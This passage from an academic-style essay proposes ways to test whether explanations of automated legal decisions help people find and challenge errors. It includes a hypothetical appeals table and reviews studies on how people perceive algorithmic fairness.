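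Researchers can't simply apply Guo and colleagues' framework to legal judgements, because there is no correct length to score a prison sentence against, and nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have returned to court if released.

The grounds of a decision, such as whether a man missed one hearing or two, are easier to check than the decision itself. To compare two kinds of notice, a researcher could write case files, put a known error in some, give each participant one kind of notice, and count how many find and challenge the error. The files should be fictional, because nobody should plant mistakes in real ones, but the participants should be people who have faced such decisions.

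Suppose 1,000 participants receive a refusal, and 50 of their files contain an error that affected the result. One version of the notice gives a single counterfactual, and the other lists the facts used.

| Result | Counterfactual only | List of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals that identify a real error | 10 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Appeals where there was no error | 190 of 950 | 190 of 950 |
| All appeals | 200 | 220 |
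| Share of appeals that are well founded | 5% | 14% |

The list of facts is three times as good at exposing errors, but the total number of appeals is almost the same. An agency that counted only appeals would miss the improvement, and one that treated fewer appeals as a sign of success would choose the worse notice.

The other criteria need their own tests. To check that an explanation describes what the system "actually applied", an authority with access to the system can change the facts that a notice mentions and see whether the result changes as stated. For consistency, researchers can give the same file to several judges and measure how much their decisions and reasons vary with and without the explanation. Judges who all defer to a biased score will agree with each other, so researchers can also give judges pairs of files that differ only in something the law forbids them to consider.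 For appeals, lawyers who didn't see the original decision could read the record and say what part the score played. If researchers had randomly withheld the score from some of the judges, they could compare the lawyers' answers with the score's measured effect.

Studies of people subject to automated decisions have mostly measured their perceptions, rather than whether an explanation serves its legal purpose. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) asked people how just they found hypothetical automated decisions with different kinds of explanation. The kind of explanation mattered mainly when the same person could compare several, but applicants usually see only one. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) gave 267 participants a loan scenario and found that explanations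 made people feel better informed, while a chance to appeal made the procedure seem fairer. The two effects were separate, so an agency can't use an explanation to make up for the lack of an appeal.

For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019) held workshops on child welfare with 83 people, including families involved with the system and staff who worked in it. Much of the participants' discomfort with algorithms came from a general distrust of the existing system. A better explanation of a score may not help a parent much if she doesn't believe the agency will listen to her objection.

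These three studies bear on dignity and trust, which matter in their own right, but none measured whether a person could use an explanation to find a real error and get it corrected, which is the main purpose the Court of Justice gave to the right. Agencies could start collecting this evidence from the appeals they already receive by recording which ground each person disputed, whether the notice had mentioned it, and whether the person was right. They would also have to audit some decisions that nobody appealed, because people who don't understand an explanation may never appeal.
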